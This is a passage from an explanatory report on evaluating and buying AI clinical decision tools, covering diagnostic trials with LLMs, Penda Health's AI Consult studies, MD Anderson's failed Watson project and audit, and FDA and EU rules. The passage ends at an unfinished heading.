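A chatbot designed to ask questions may help people more. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. One group got a chatbot with minimal instructions, and the other got one that asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect at the visit, and built a list of questions for the doctor. The analysis covered 802 American adults between November 2025 and May 2026. After using the structured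 chatbot, 73.8 percent felt prepared, compared with 57.0 percent after using the plain one. Doctors who did not know the study's design also found the structured chatbot's help more comprehensive.

This result favors the structured design, but every group used AI, so the study can't show whether either chatbot was better than a sheet of paper. The doctors' ratings of a conversation also had no significant correlation with the patients' ratings. A patient can feel well prepared by a conversation that a doctor finds incomplete. Tan and colleagues, who all worked at Google, called for further studies of the visits themselves and of patients' health outcomes.

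### Doctors with a language model

Doctors bring much more medical knowledge to a chatbot, but they do not always benefit from one either. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. All of them could use their normal references, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

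GPT-4 scored 92 percent by itself. A researcher had refined the instructions for those runs, while the physicians received no training and wrote their own questions. The result suggests that a hospital can't expect a benefit just from giving doctors access to a model, even if the model does the task better than they do.

Several later trials found clear gains. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial of 68 students, 77.5 percent of answers from students using a model listed the correct diagnosis first, compared with 32.4 percent in the control group. For a case of a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3 percent and zero. Specialists would probably gain less, because students have more room to improve on such cases.

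Training physicians to use AI may also matter. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial of 60 physicians who had received such training. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a research talk, reports a gain of 27.5 percentage points in what appears to be the same trial. The summary attributes the gain to the training, but if all 60 physicians were trained, the trial measured only the benefit of having a model after training and can't show how much the training added.

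The choice of comparison can make a tool look better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested software based on GPT-4o that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with the software and 62.3 percent without it. The researchers did not let the doctors look anything up in either condition. The doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues had their usual references, which may be one reason GPT-4 added so little there. Staff of Medsys AI, which makes the software, co-wrote the Spanish study.

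An average gain in accuracy can hide new mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then again after seeing an AI system's answer. The system, which used the model Llama 4 Scout, searched medical sources and cited them. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. Their decisions depended heavily on whether a citation seemed to support the system's answer.

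| Situation | Physicians who ended with the right answer, when a citation seemed to support the system | When no citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting the citations was usually sensible. On questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 92.9 percent of the time when at least two of the three physicians found a supporting citation, and 65.8 percent of the time otherwise. But a citation that seemed to support a wrong answer was very persuasive, even though the study had asked the physicians to judge each source. Doctors in a busy clinic may check the sources less closely.

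Training does not remove the danger that doctors will follow wrong advice from an AI system. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked on six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got correct recommendations for every case, while the other half got recommendations that the researchers had altered to include errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent on average and the second 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them averaged about 28 points.

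The physicians in this trial's comparison group received AI advice without errors, although KAUST's summary describes them as unassisted. The trial therefore shows that physicians do worse with wrong AI advice than with correct advice, but not whether they would have done better with no AI.

Researchers have also tested a model alone on records from real emergency patients, without tidying them first. At early decision points, it matched or exceeded the attending physicians' accuracy, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases To Warrant Clinical Testing* (2026). Clinical testing is the right next step even after a very good result for a model alone, given how differently doctors and models have performed together.

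### Patients in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has done such testing with real patients. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by an internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green when it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

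In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of the notes and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. About 49 percent of visits in the AI group had a treatment error, compared with about 57 percent in the other group. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

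The tool had much less effect at first. Penda also ran it silently for the other clinicians, recording the alerts they would have seen. In the first weeks, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians with the tool often ignored it. Penda then coached them, recruited enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and told each clinician how their rate compared with others'. The share fell to 20 percent in the AI group and stayed at 40 percent in the other group.

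The improvement therefore came from the software and the coaching together, and a hospital that only installs the software shouldn't expect as much. Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts is also risky because it rewards them for following alerts even when the alerts are wrong.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. About eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group who answered a follow-up call said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, and chance could explain the difference. The reviewers never saw the patients, so some of the measured improvement may have come from more complete notes.

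The main outcome of a second trial in the same network was patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged these events without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

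Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI. The direction changed because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. Either result could be quoted selectively to argue for or against the system, but neither difference was statistically significant. The adjusted results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

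The trial was large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2 to 1 percent, which would have been a very large effect. Detecting a fall to 1.5 percent would take four to five times as many patients, roughly 40,000. The result makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible and could be worthwhile for a tool that costs four cents per patient.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Just below the headline, it reports that patients' outcomes did not change significantly. Both statements are accurate, but a buyer who reads only the headline could easily assume that patients recovered better.

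The Kenyan physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284. Since most of the advice was sound, ignoring good advice was probably a bigger problem in Nairobi than accepting bad advice, the opposite of the danger at Songdo.

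Agweyu and colleagues attributed no serious harm to the tool. They warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms, and that it tested one version of GPT-4o in a private network that already audited its care closely. A clinic with weaker supervision might gain more from the tool, or have more trouble catching its mistakes.

### Designing a sound trial

A hospital rarely gives new software to all its staff at once, so it can draw lots to decide who gets it first. Penda's first study worked much like this. Drawing lots among clinicians is usually better than among patients, because a doctor who learns something from the software will still know it when treating a control patient.

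The comparison group should work as it would if the hospital did not buy the product, with its usual references and colleagues. If doctors already use a free chatbot, the hospital should record that, and it may be useful to test whether the new product is any better than the chatbot. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists other possible comparisons, such as a model alone against a model with a physician. That comparison matters if the hospital is relying on the physician to catch errors.

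The participants should resemble the eventual users, including junior doctors on night shifts and staff who dislike the software. Enthusiasts at a teaching hospital can't stand in for generalists at a clinic like Songdo. If patients will use the product, the hospital needs to test it with patients of different ages and education levels who describe their symptoms in their own words. Simulated patients are useful for finding faults early, but they did not reveal the main problem in the Oxford-led study by Bean and colleagues.

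Before anyone sees a result, the hospital should write down its main outcome, how it will count it and how many participants it needs. According to the primer, some outcomes are easier to trace to the software, while others, such as deaths, matter more but have many other causes. The hospital could choose one of each. For a cancer adviser, it could ask outside specialists to judge treatment plans without knowing who had the software, and count unplanned admissions during treatment. Agreement with the software should never be the main outcome, because people who follow bad advice would raise the score.

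Some test cases must contain wrong advice. These cases should be invented, as in the Pakistani trial, because nobody should plant errors in the care of real patients. The errors should be believable, and some should come with a citation that seems to support them. The hospital also needs to know how often doctors would make the same mistake without the software. Cusacovich and colleagues measured this by recording the software's suggestions even when doctors couldn't see them. When the leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who didn't see it. So the software accounted for at most about 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance.

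The hospital should then count corrected and new mistakes separately and grade both by severity. In the dermatology study, physicians corrected nearly five wrong answers for every right one they changed to a wrong one. That helps patients overall if the mistakes are equally serious, but if the new ones do more than five times as much harm on average, patients are worse off despite the higher accuracy.

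Finally, the trial needs a fixed version of the software or a written plan for updates. The software includes the model, its instructions, the documents it searches and the screen that doctors see. Cusacovich and colleagues allowed no changes during their study, which is the simplest approach for a short trial. In a longer trial, the software may need a new treatment guideline, so the plan should say which updates are allowed and require a date for each. Researchers can then compare results before and after an update. The trial by Agweyu and colleagues appeared in June 2026, almost a year after the last patient enrolled, and developers had released stronger models by then. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but doctors who have learned to trust it may also catch fewer of them, so a hospital that wants to switch should first repeat the invented cases, including those with wrong advice,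 with some of its own clinicians.

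## Buying and installing the system

Before a hospital can run a trial like Penda Health's, somebody has to write a contract and connect the software to the patient records. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent more than four years and $62.1 million on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a Watson-based system that never went into clinical use. It was a different system from Watson for Oncology, the product that IBM sold.

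### From one blood disease to a network of hospitals

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. According to CIO, a magazine for IT managers, the adviser was originally meant only for myelodysplastic syndrome, a disease in which the bone marrow makes faulty blood cells. The hospital added five types of leukaemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later. It extended the IBM contract 12 times, about once every four months.

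Starting with one disease was sensible, but the hospital saw few patients who had it. Dinsmore puts the number at about 300 a year in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, a hostile commentary on the project. Even if the hospital had tested the adviser on a full year's patients and found no severe errors, it could have claimed only that the true rate of severe errors was probably below 1 percent.

Live testing of the leukaemia version began on October 1, 2013. Four months later, the hospital asked the university's governing board for up to $15 million more to pay an outside firm to help take the adviser to ordinary cancer practices. The request, recorded in the University of Texas System Board of Regents' *Meeting of the U. T. System Board of Regents* (2014), described the first results as positive and the tool's feasibility as proven, but gave no accuracy figure. The hospital planned to expand in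 phases and return to the board for later contracts "if successful", without specifying what would count as success.

The consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) got a contract that included trying the adviser at other hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, but no such pilot took place. Lynda Chin, the scientist who led the project, told the university's auditors that outside partners had shown little interest and that security reviews of the cloud database had taken too long. Dinsmore thinks these explanations conflict, because a hospital with no interest would never reach a security review, but they could both be true of different hospitals. Either way, MD Anderson could have asked one outside clinic to complete a security review before paying for a plan to reach many.

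Some of the hospital's doctors were impressed. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes a June 2015 newspaper interview in which Koichi Takahashi, a leukaemia specialist, called Watson's ability to summarise a patient's history "amazing" and added, "He beats me." A good summary would have been useful even without treatment advice.

In 2016, MD Anderson replaced its medical records system, ClinicStation, with one from the company Epic. The pilots had all used ClinicStation, and nobody adapted the adviser to Epic, so it no longer received current patient data. Its information on drugs and clinical trials was also out of date. IBM stopped supporting the adviser on September 1, 2016. Under the agreement then in force, it was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use", and doctors could not use it to treat patients.

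The change of records system explains why testing could not resume, but not why nearly three years of testing had not produced a version ready for patients.

### What the auditors examined

On January 31, 2017, the University of Texas System released its audit of how the hospital had bought the Watson system. *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the audit report as a special review of procurement procedures.

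MD Anderson had paid IBM almost $40 million. Reports of PwC's share range from just over $21 million in CIO to nearly $23 million in Ars Technica. The higher figure fits the total better if the hospital paid only these two firms.

The auditors found that MD Anderson had awarded six of seven service agreements without competitive bidding, according to Fierce Biotech's *Clouded by MD Anderson audit, IBM Watson unveils new partnerships*. CIO puts the value of the six at $51.4 million. A hospital can sometimes justify buying from a single supplier, but MD Anderson had not formally justified and approved two of these purchases. Someone had also signed a change order without the authority to do so.

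Fees were "consistently set just below the amount that would have required Board approval". CIO reports that the hospital spent almost all the money without the board's approval. That is hard to reconcile with the board's own papers, which show that it approved the leukaemia contract on February 13, 2013, and considered the $15 million request a year later. The finding about the size of the fees is safer to rely on. Whatever the reason, splitting work into smaller contracts can keep a board from seeing a project's total cost.

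The project had also bypassed the hospital's IT department, which would normally have approved and overseen it. The auditors suggested that IT leaders could have helped connect Watson to the hospital's other software.

The auditors found that the hospital had paid some invoices whether or not the supplier had delivered the agreed services, and had paid others late. It had also spent donations before they arrived, which left the project with a deficit of $11.59 million. Dinsmore suggests that a donor's pledge of $50 million gave the team false assurance about the budget. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because a department spending its own budget would have had to give up something else.

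The auditors cautioned readers not to take their report as an opinion on the system's "scientific basis or functional capabilities", which the university had asked an outside consultant to review separately. The audit is good evidence that the hospital lacked the controls to find out what it was getting for its money, but citing it as proof that Watson could not advise on cancer is a misuse.

### Replies from the hospital and IBM

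In Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, Chin called the project "a success technically" and said it "can deliver what we designed it to do." She thought the rules for IT projects did not apply because she regarded it as an experiment. She said the hospital's senior IT managers had attended her weekly meetings and could have objected. She called her signature on the change order an honest mistake that staff had quickly corrected.

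Chin also disputed the finding on invoices. She said the team had reviewed the work and IBM and PwC had met their obligations, though not exactly as contracts written 18 months earlier had described them. William McRaven, the university's chancellor, agreed that research goals shift, but wrote that the "incomplete documentary record" made it impossible to tell whether the contractors had met the revised milestones.

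Both could be right. A research team often learns that its first plan was wrong, and holding a supplier to that plan would waste money. But each time the plan changes, somebody has to write down the new goal and how to recognise success. Without that record, neither Chin nor the auditors could prove whether IBM had delivered.

Chin's defence also raises the question of who should pay for an experiment. The press criticised the arrangement partly because the hospital had paid for much of the research, according to BioWorld's *Watson Health uses ASCO as springboard in oncology sector*. A hospital that knowingly funds research accepts that it may get no working product. It can ask the supplier to share the cost or the revenue from later sales.

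An IBM spokesperson called the project a success that MD Anderson "likely could have" deployed if it had chosen to continue. That may have been true of a future version, but IBM's own agreement described the existing one as not ready. IBM's claim that the auditors had assessed procurement and not the system's value was better supported.

IBM then used the same audit as evidence that the system worked. Its statement claimed that Watson had achieved 90 percent accuracy in lung cancer, "as reported in the state's finding". The auditors had written that oncology staff told them about an internal pilot with accuracy "near 90 percent", but they had not checked the figure. They also wrote that the system needed significant updating before further tests, which IBM left out.

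### How well the adviser read patient records

The project team published better technical evidence in 2018. Their paper in *The Oncologist*, *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*, describes tests on past patients' records. The researchers had established correct answers for about 1,000 patients. They used the F1 score to measure how well the software found facts in doctors' notes. The score combines precision (the share of the facts the software reports that are right) and recall (the share of the facts in the record that it finds).

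> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The software scored 90 to 96 percent on facts that do not depend on time, such as the diagnosis, but 63 to 65 percent on facts that do, such as the sequence of a patient's treatments. If a record contains 25 treatment events and a system lists 25 events and gets 16 right, its precision, recall and F1 are all 64 percent. It has missed nine real events and reported nine wrong ones.

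Errors like these are serious in cancer care because the next treatment often depends on the previous ones. A system that overlooks an earlier course of chemotherapy could recommend drugs that have already failed for that patient.

Dark Daily, a newsletter for laboratory managers, quotes IEEE Spectrum's judgement that Watson could not extract information from patients' records as the researchers had expected. The paper supports that judgement for treatment histories, but the scores for diagnoses were respectable.

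The results for treatment advice look much better. The adviser found 99.9 percent of the approved options in the reference answers, and 88 percent of the options it suggested were correct. *Research and Application of Artificial Intelligence Based on Electronic Health Records*, a review, identifies these as lung cancer results. In matching patients to clinical trials, recall was 97.9 percent and precision was 96.9 percent.

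The software suggested nearly every suitable drug even though it often misread treatment histories. This may be because the approved options depend mostly on facts it extracted accurately, such as the type of tumour, or because people corrected the patient profiles before the software used them. A buyer shown figures like these should ask whether the supplier used corrected profiles, because a busy clinic will have only the uncorrected ones the software builds.

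Chin's account to STAT fits the weak scores. She said the records contained shorthand and errors, and that a shortage of patients stopped the project from advancing the standard of care. "You may have 10,000 patients for lung cancer," she said. "That is still not a very big number when you think about it." If ten yes-or-no facts affect how patients respond to a drug, there are 1,024 possible combinations, which leaves about ten patients for each, too few to show which of two drugs works better. MD Anderson would have needed records from many other hospitals to find new patterns, though not to apply existing guidelines.

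Timing is still difficult for newer software. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Research unlocks insights into lung cancer evolution from electronic medical records* describes a system that scored 79.7 percent on finding facts about how tumours had changed and 62.0 percent on placing them in time. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *UW-BioNLP at ChemoTimelines 2025*, used language models to build timelines of chemotherapy, and their best official score was 0.678 out of 1. The tasks and measures differ, so these scores can't be used to rank the systems against Watson. Zhang and colleagues got their best result with a fairly small model, and the leading models of late 2026 may do considerably better. A hospital should still test timelines separately, because a system can have a high average score and do poorly on timing.

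### The price of Watson for Oncology

Hospitals that bought IBM's finished product, Watson for Oncology, took on much less risk than MD Anderson, which spent $62.1 million on its own Watson project. At the top price of $1,000 per patient, that money would have paid for Watson for Oncology's advice on about 62,000 patients.

A hospital with 500 new cancer patients a year would have paid a fee of $100,000 to $500,000, sometimes plus consulting charges. It would also have had to pay for either a link to its medical records or the time of someone like Jean Thompson, the nurse at Jupiter, whose 90 minutes of typing a week come to 78 hours a year. The link would not have removed all that work. IBM told STAT that Watson could extract text from records but that a clinician had to verify it, as Scientific American reports.

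A hospital should therefore measure the staff time a product uses as well as the time it saves. If a language model drafts a summary in seconds but a doctor needs six minutes to check it against the record, the hospital should compare those six minutes with the time the doctor would take to write the summary.

A hospital also has to be honest about why it is buying. A doctor at Jupiter told IBM that his hospital had bought Watson for marketing. Such a purchase can succeed without helping any patients, because the advertising works equally well whether the system's advice is good or bad. So a hospital with that motive has little reason to test the advice.

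### Testing on the hospital's own records

The cheapest useful test uses records the hospital already has. Staff can take the records of a few hundred recent patients and cut each one off at the moment when doctors chose the treatment, because later notes would reveal the decision. The records should keep their abbreviations, contradictions and misspellings. Two people who haven't seen the software's output should each list the important facts and dates, then compare lists to find their own mistakes.

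The hospital can then run the software twice on each patient, once on the raw record and once on the corrected facts. If the advice is dangerous only in the first run, the software misread the record. If it is dangerous in both, the software gives bad advice even from correct facts. This test could have shown which fault led Watson to recommend bevacizumab for a bleeding patient.

Many hospitals skip local testing. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65 percent of American hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had checked it for bias. Hospitals with more money and those that built their own models were more likely to test. The survey mostly concerned older software that estimates risks, and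 language models are harder to check because their answers are longer and more varied.

### Running the software out of sight

A hospital can next connect the software to live records but hide its advice from the doctors treating patients. Penda Health did this for half its clinicians in Nairobi, which let it count the alerts they would have seen. Running the software this way for a few weeks can reveal blood results that arrive too late, or a drug list that the software reads from the wrong field. Testing on old records will not expose either fault, because those records are already complete.

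One doctor outside the treating team should read the software's hidden advice each day, with authority to step in if the advice points to a danger the team has missed. It would be hard to explain to a family that the hospital had withheld a warning for the sake of a test.

A silent run can't show how doctors will respond to the advice, so it does not replace a trial with users. But it is quick enough to repeat whenever the hospital changes its records system. In its 2025 guidance on language models, the European Society for Medical Oncology recommends testing systems linked to medical records before use, and validating them again when data sources or working processes change. MD Anderson's switch to Epic was such a change. Hospitals plan these switches long in advance, so the contract can specify who will adapt the software, by when and at whose expense.

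### Paying for results and agreeing when to stop

MD Anderson's contract did link one payment to results. According to Dinsmore, if the adviser went into full operation, the hospital would pay IBM about one-third of the value it derived from Watson, with a minimum of $450,000 a month. But "value" could mean lives saved, hours saved or extra patients attracted to Houston. The hospital would also owe at least $5.4 million a year even if it derived no value from Watson.

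A contract can instead release the fee in stages. The percentages here are only an illustration, and each hospital would have to add its own limits:

| Stage | What the hospital measures | Share of the fee | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | Facts and treatment dates read correctly; severe errors in the advice | 20% | Severe errors exceed the agreed limit |
| Silent run | Patients whose current data arrive complete and on time | 20% | The supplier can't repair the link by an agreed date |
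| Use by some doctors | Quality of treatment plans; staff time per patient | 30% | Plans get worse, or checking takes longer than the work it replaces |
| Full use for a year | The same measures, for the version then in use | 30% | The supplier ends support or lets its guidelines go out of date |

Someone other than the supplier should measure the results. The measures must not include how often doctors agree with the software, because the supplier could then earn more by making its advice more persuasive. If the goals change, both sides should sign the new measure before the hospital pays the next invoice. Doing so would have settled the argument between Chin and the auditors.

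Small suppliers may be unable to wait a year for 30 percent of their money. A hospital can pay them for agreed pieces of work along the way, as long as it is clear that these payments are for development and that the hospital has not yet accepted a product.

The contract should also set conditions for adding new uses. MD Anderson expanded its project from one disease to six, and then to lung cancer, while the first version was still not ready for patients. *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, a 2026 article, reports that current AI in cancer care mostly does narrow diagnostic tasks, such as finding growths during a colonoscopy. A hospital can tell fairly quickly whether a tool like that works. A hospital that buys an adviser for six diseases needs separate results for each one, because good results for leukaemia don't justify turning on the advice for lung cancer.

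### Who decides

Chin conceived the project, led it and arranged its contracts. She was married to Ronald DePinho, the hospital's president, so an employee with doubts would have had to raise them against both the project's leader and the head of the hospital. This doesn't show that the adviser was bad or that Chin or DePinho acted dishonestly. After the audit, DePinho wrote to staff praising the project's "pioneering accomplishments" and explaining that the hospital had paused it to develop a more mature commercial plan.

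A project's sponsor usually knows the most about it and should present the evidence. The decision to continue should belong to people whose reputations and budgets do not depend on it. This group needs to include a doctor who would use the system and someone who runs the medical records, and it needs the power to stop payment. MD Anderson's IT leaders attended the weekly meetings, but Chin took their silence as consent. A signature from each of them at every stage would have left less room for misunderstanding.

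Accreditors have begun to ask for formal oversight of this kind. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published joint guidance on using AI responsibly. It covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, safety reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital could set up a committee for every item and still let a project's leader judge whether the project had worked. MD Anderson had purchasing rules, an IT approval process and a board that reviewed large contracts, but the project either bypassed each of these or went ahead without waiting for it.

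## Watching and correcting the system after release

A committee can approve only the version of a system that it has seen, but both the software and the medicine will keep changing. When treatment for metastatic lung cancer changed within a week, Watson for Oncology could not be updated as quickly. "It's been a struggle to update, I'll be honest," said Mark Kris, its lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Scientific American reports that somebody had to add the new literature and then new training cases. Until that was done, Watson could go on showing the old treatment in green. A generalist in Mongolia who relied on Watson might not have noticed that the advice was out of date, though an oncologist who followed the conference news would have.

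IBM was also slow to disclose faults it knew about. Andrew Norden's slides about unsafe advice circulated among IBM managers in June and July 2017, but the public learned of them only in July 2018, when STAT obtained parts of them. IBM kept selling the product, and in April 2018 John Kelly, the senior vice president whose division included Watson, said the cancer adviser was "going fabulously". IBM had agreements with more than 50 hospitals in September 2017 and counted 230 in July 2018, although the second figure may include customers for its genomics product.

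IBM may have warned some customers privately. But a hospital considering the product that spring could not have learned from IBM's public statements that the company's own specialists had found unsafe recommendations.

### What a buyer could have checked

IBM responded to STAT's report by pointing to 11 software releases in the past year. That pace suggests that IBM was working hard on the product, but it doesn't show what the releases fixed, and IBM's statement did not connect any of them to the faults in the slides. Vincent The, whose Dutch company was helping IBM bring Watson to hospitals in the Netherlands, told STAT in June 2018 that the system was "maturing quite a bit" but was still not good enough for his purposes.

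Even without seeing the slides, a hospital could have asked IBM what each release changed and why. It could also have entered the same 20 cases before and after a release to see whether the advice changed as IBM had described. To measure how long updates took, it could have picked a guideline change with a known date and asked IBM when Watson's advice began to reflect it.

A hospital considering Watson could also have called existing customers without IBM on the line. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center was already telling IBM that the hospital couldn't use Watson for most cases, and might have told a doctor at another hospital the same thing.

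### Why no regulator had required a trial

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on December 13, 2016, took certain decision support out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out four conditions that the software must meet:

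1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results, clinical studies or guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

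The fourth condition concerns what the maker intends doctors to do, so a maker can meet it without a trial showing that doctors do review the advice. However, the FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review it. Doctors at UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia followed nearly all of Watson's suggestions, which seems inconsistent with the independent review described in the law.

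STAT reported in October 2017 that IBM had lobbied Congress to keep software like Watson free of FDA regulation. IBM had an obvious interest in the exemption, but there is also a reasonable argument for it. Doctors use textbooks that no regulator has approved, and if the FDA had to review every change to this kind of software, the lung cancer update might have taken even longer. But the argument depends on doctors being able to see why the software recommends a treatment, and Taewoo Kang, the South Korean surgeon who consulted Watson about breast cancer patients, could not.

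The Act is only part of the explanation, because IBM had been selling the product since about 2014. The FDA had not settled then which decision support it would regulate, and it published its first draft guidance in December 2017. Even if the FDA had treated Watson as a device, it might not have required a trial, because it clears most of the devices it reviews on evidence that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

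### The FDA's position in 2026

The FDA issued its current guidance on January 29, 2026, replacing the January 6 version. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a law firm's note on the earlier version, describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

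Small differences in a program's task can change whether it is regulated as a device. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can fall outside device rules. If the same program predicts risk over the next 24 hours, it is a device, because a doctor in a hurry has little time to check the reasoning and is more prone to automation bias. A program that recommends treatment for cognitive impairment becomes a device if it also analyses brain scans.

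One of the FDA's examples closely resembles Watson. The software ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer, using outcomes reported in clinical studies. The FDA would not treat it as a medical device if it shows the doctor how it chose the studies, how strong each one is, why it ranked the drugs in that order, and what warnings and contraindications are on each drug's current label. For the man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, such software would have shown the doctor the warning against giving bevacizumab to patients like him.

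Watson showed users articles that had not determined its ranking. IBM could have come closer to the FDA's current standard without rebuilding the software, because the agency accepts an expert panel as a basis for recommendations. IBM would have had to tell users plainly that one or two doctors at a New York hospital had chosen the answers for each cancer, and to describe the invented cases those doctors had used.

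The FDA recommends that makers describe the data behind the software and how its logic applied to the patient. Even a language model's developer usually can't do this for a particular answer. A supplier that says the FDA doesn't regulate its product may only have made its own judgement about the law, so a hospital should ask whether the supplier considers the product a device and, if not, which of the four conditions it relies on.

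Chatbots for the public can't use this exemption, because it covers only advice to professionals. Under the guidance, software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers does "meet the definition of a device". But under older policies that still apply, the FDA does not regulate some low-risk health software, so a product can be sold without any review by the agency.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong answer would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that approach in principle but wants changes. The FDA had received hundreds of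 comments by early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). A discussion paper imposes no duties, so a hospital buying a system now can't count on the paper for protection.

### European rules and state laws

European Union law regulates software that gives medical advice even if a doctor can review the advice. The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 26, 2021, after most of Watson's sales. Under it, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher, and an outside body must assess it before sale. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that advises on cancer treatment could plausibly belong in either of the higher classes.

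The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in such devices, including record-keeping and human oversight. As passed in 2024, the act set these duties to start on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2, 2028. On either date, a hospital buying a system in December 2026 does not yet benefit from them. A simpler requirement, that people must know when they are talking to an AI, took effect on August 2, 2026.

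Several American states have passed laws about chatbots that pose as clinicians. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 489 has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that imply they are licensed to practise medicine or that a licensed person is giving the advice. In 2025, Nevada barred makers from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care, and Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy. California's law deals with false identity, so a chatbot that correctly describes itself as software can comply and still give dangerous advice, such as telling a patient with a blood clot to rest at home.

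### What Health in ChatGPT is for

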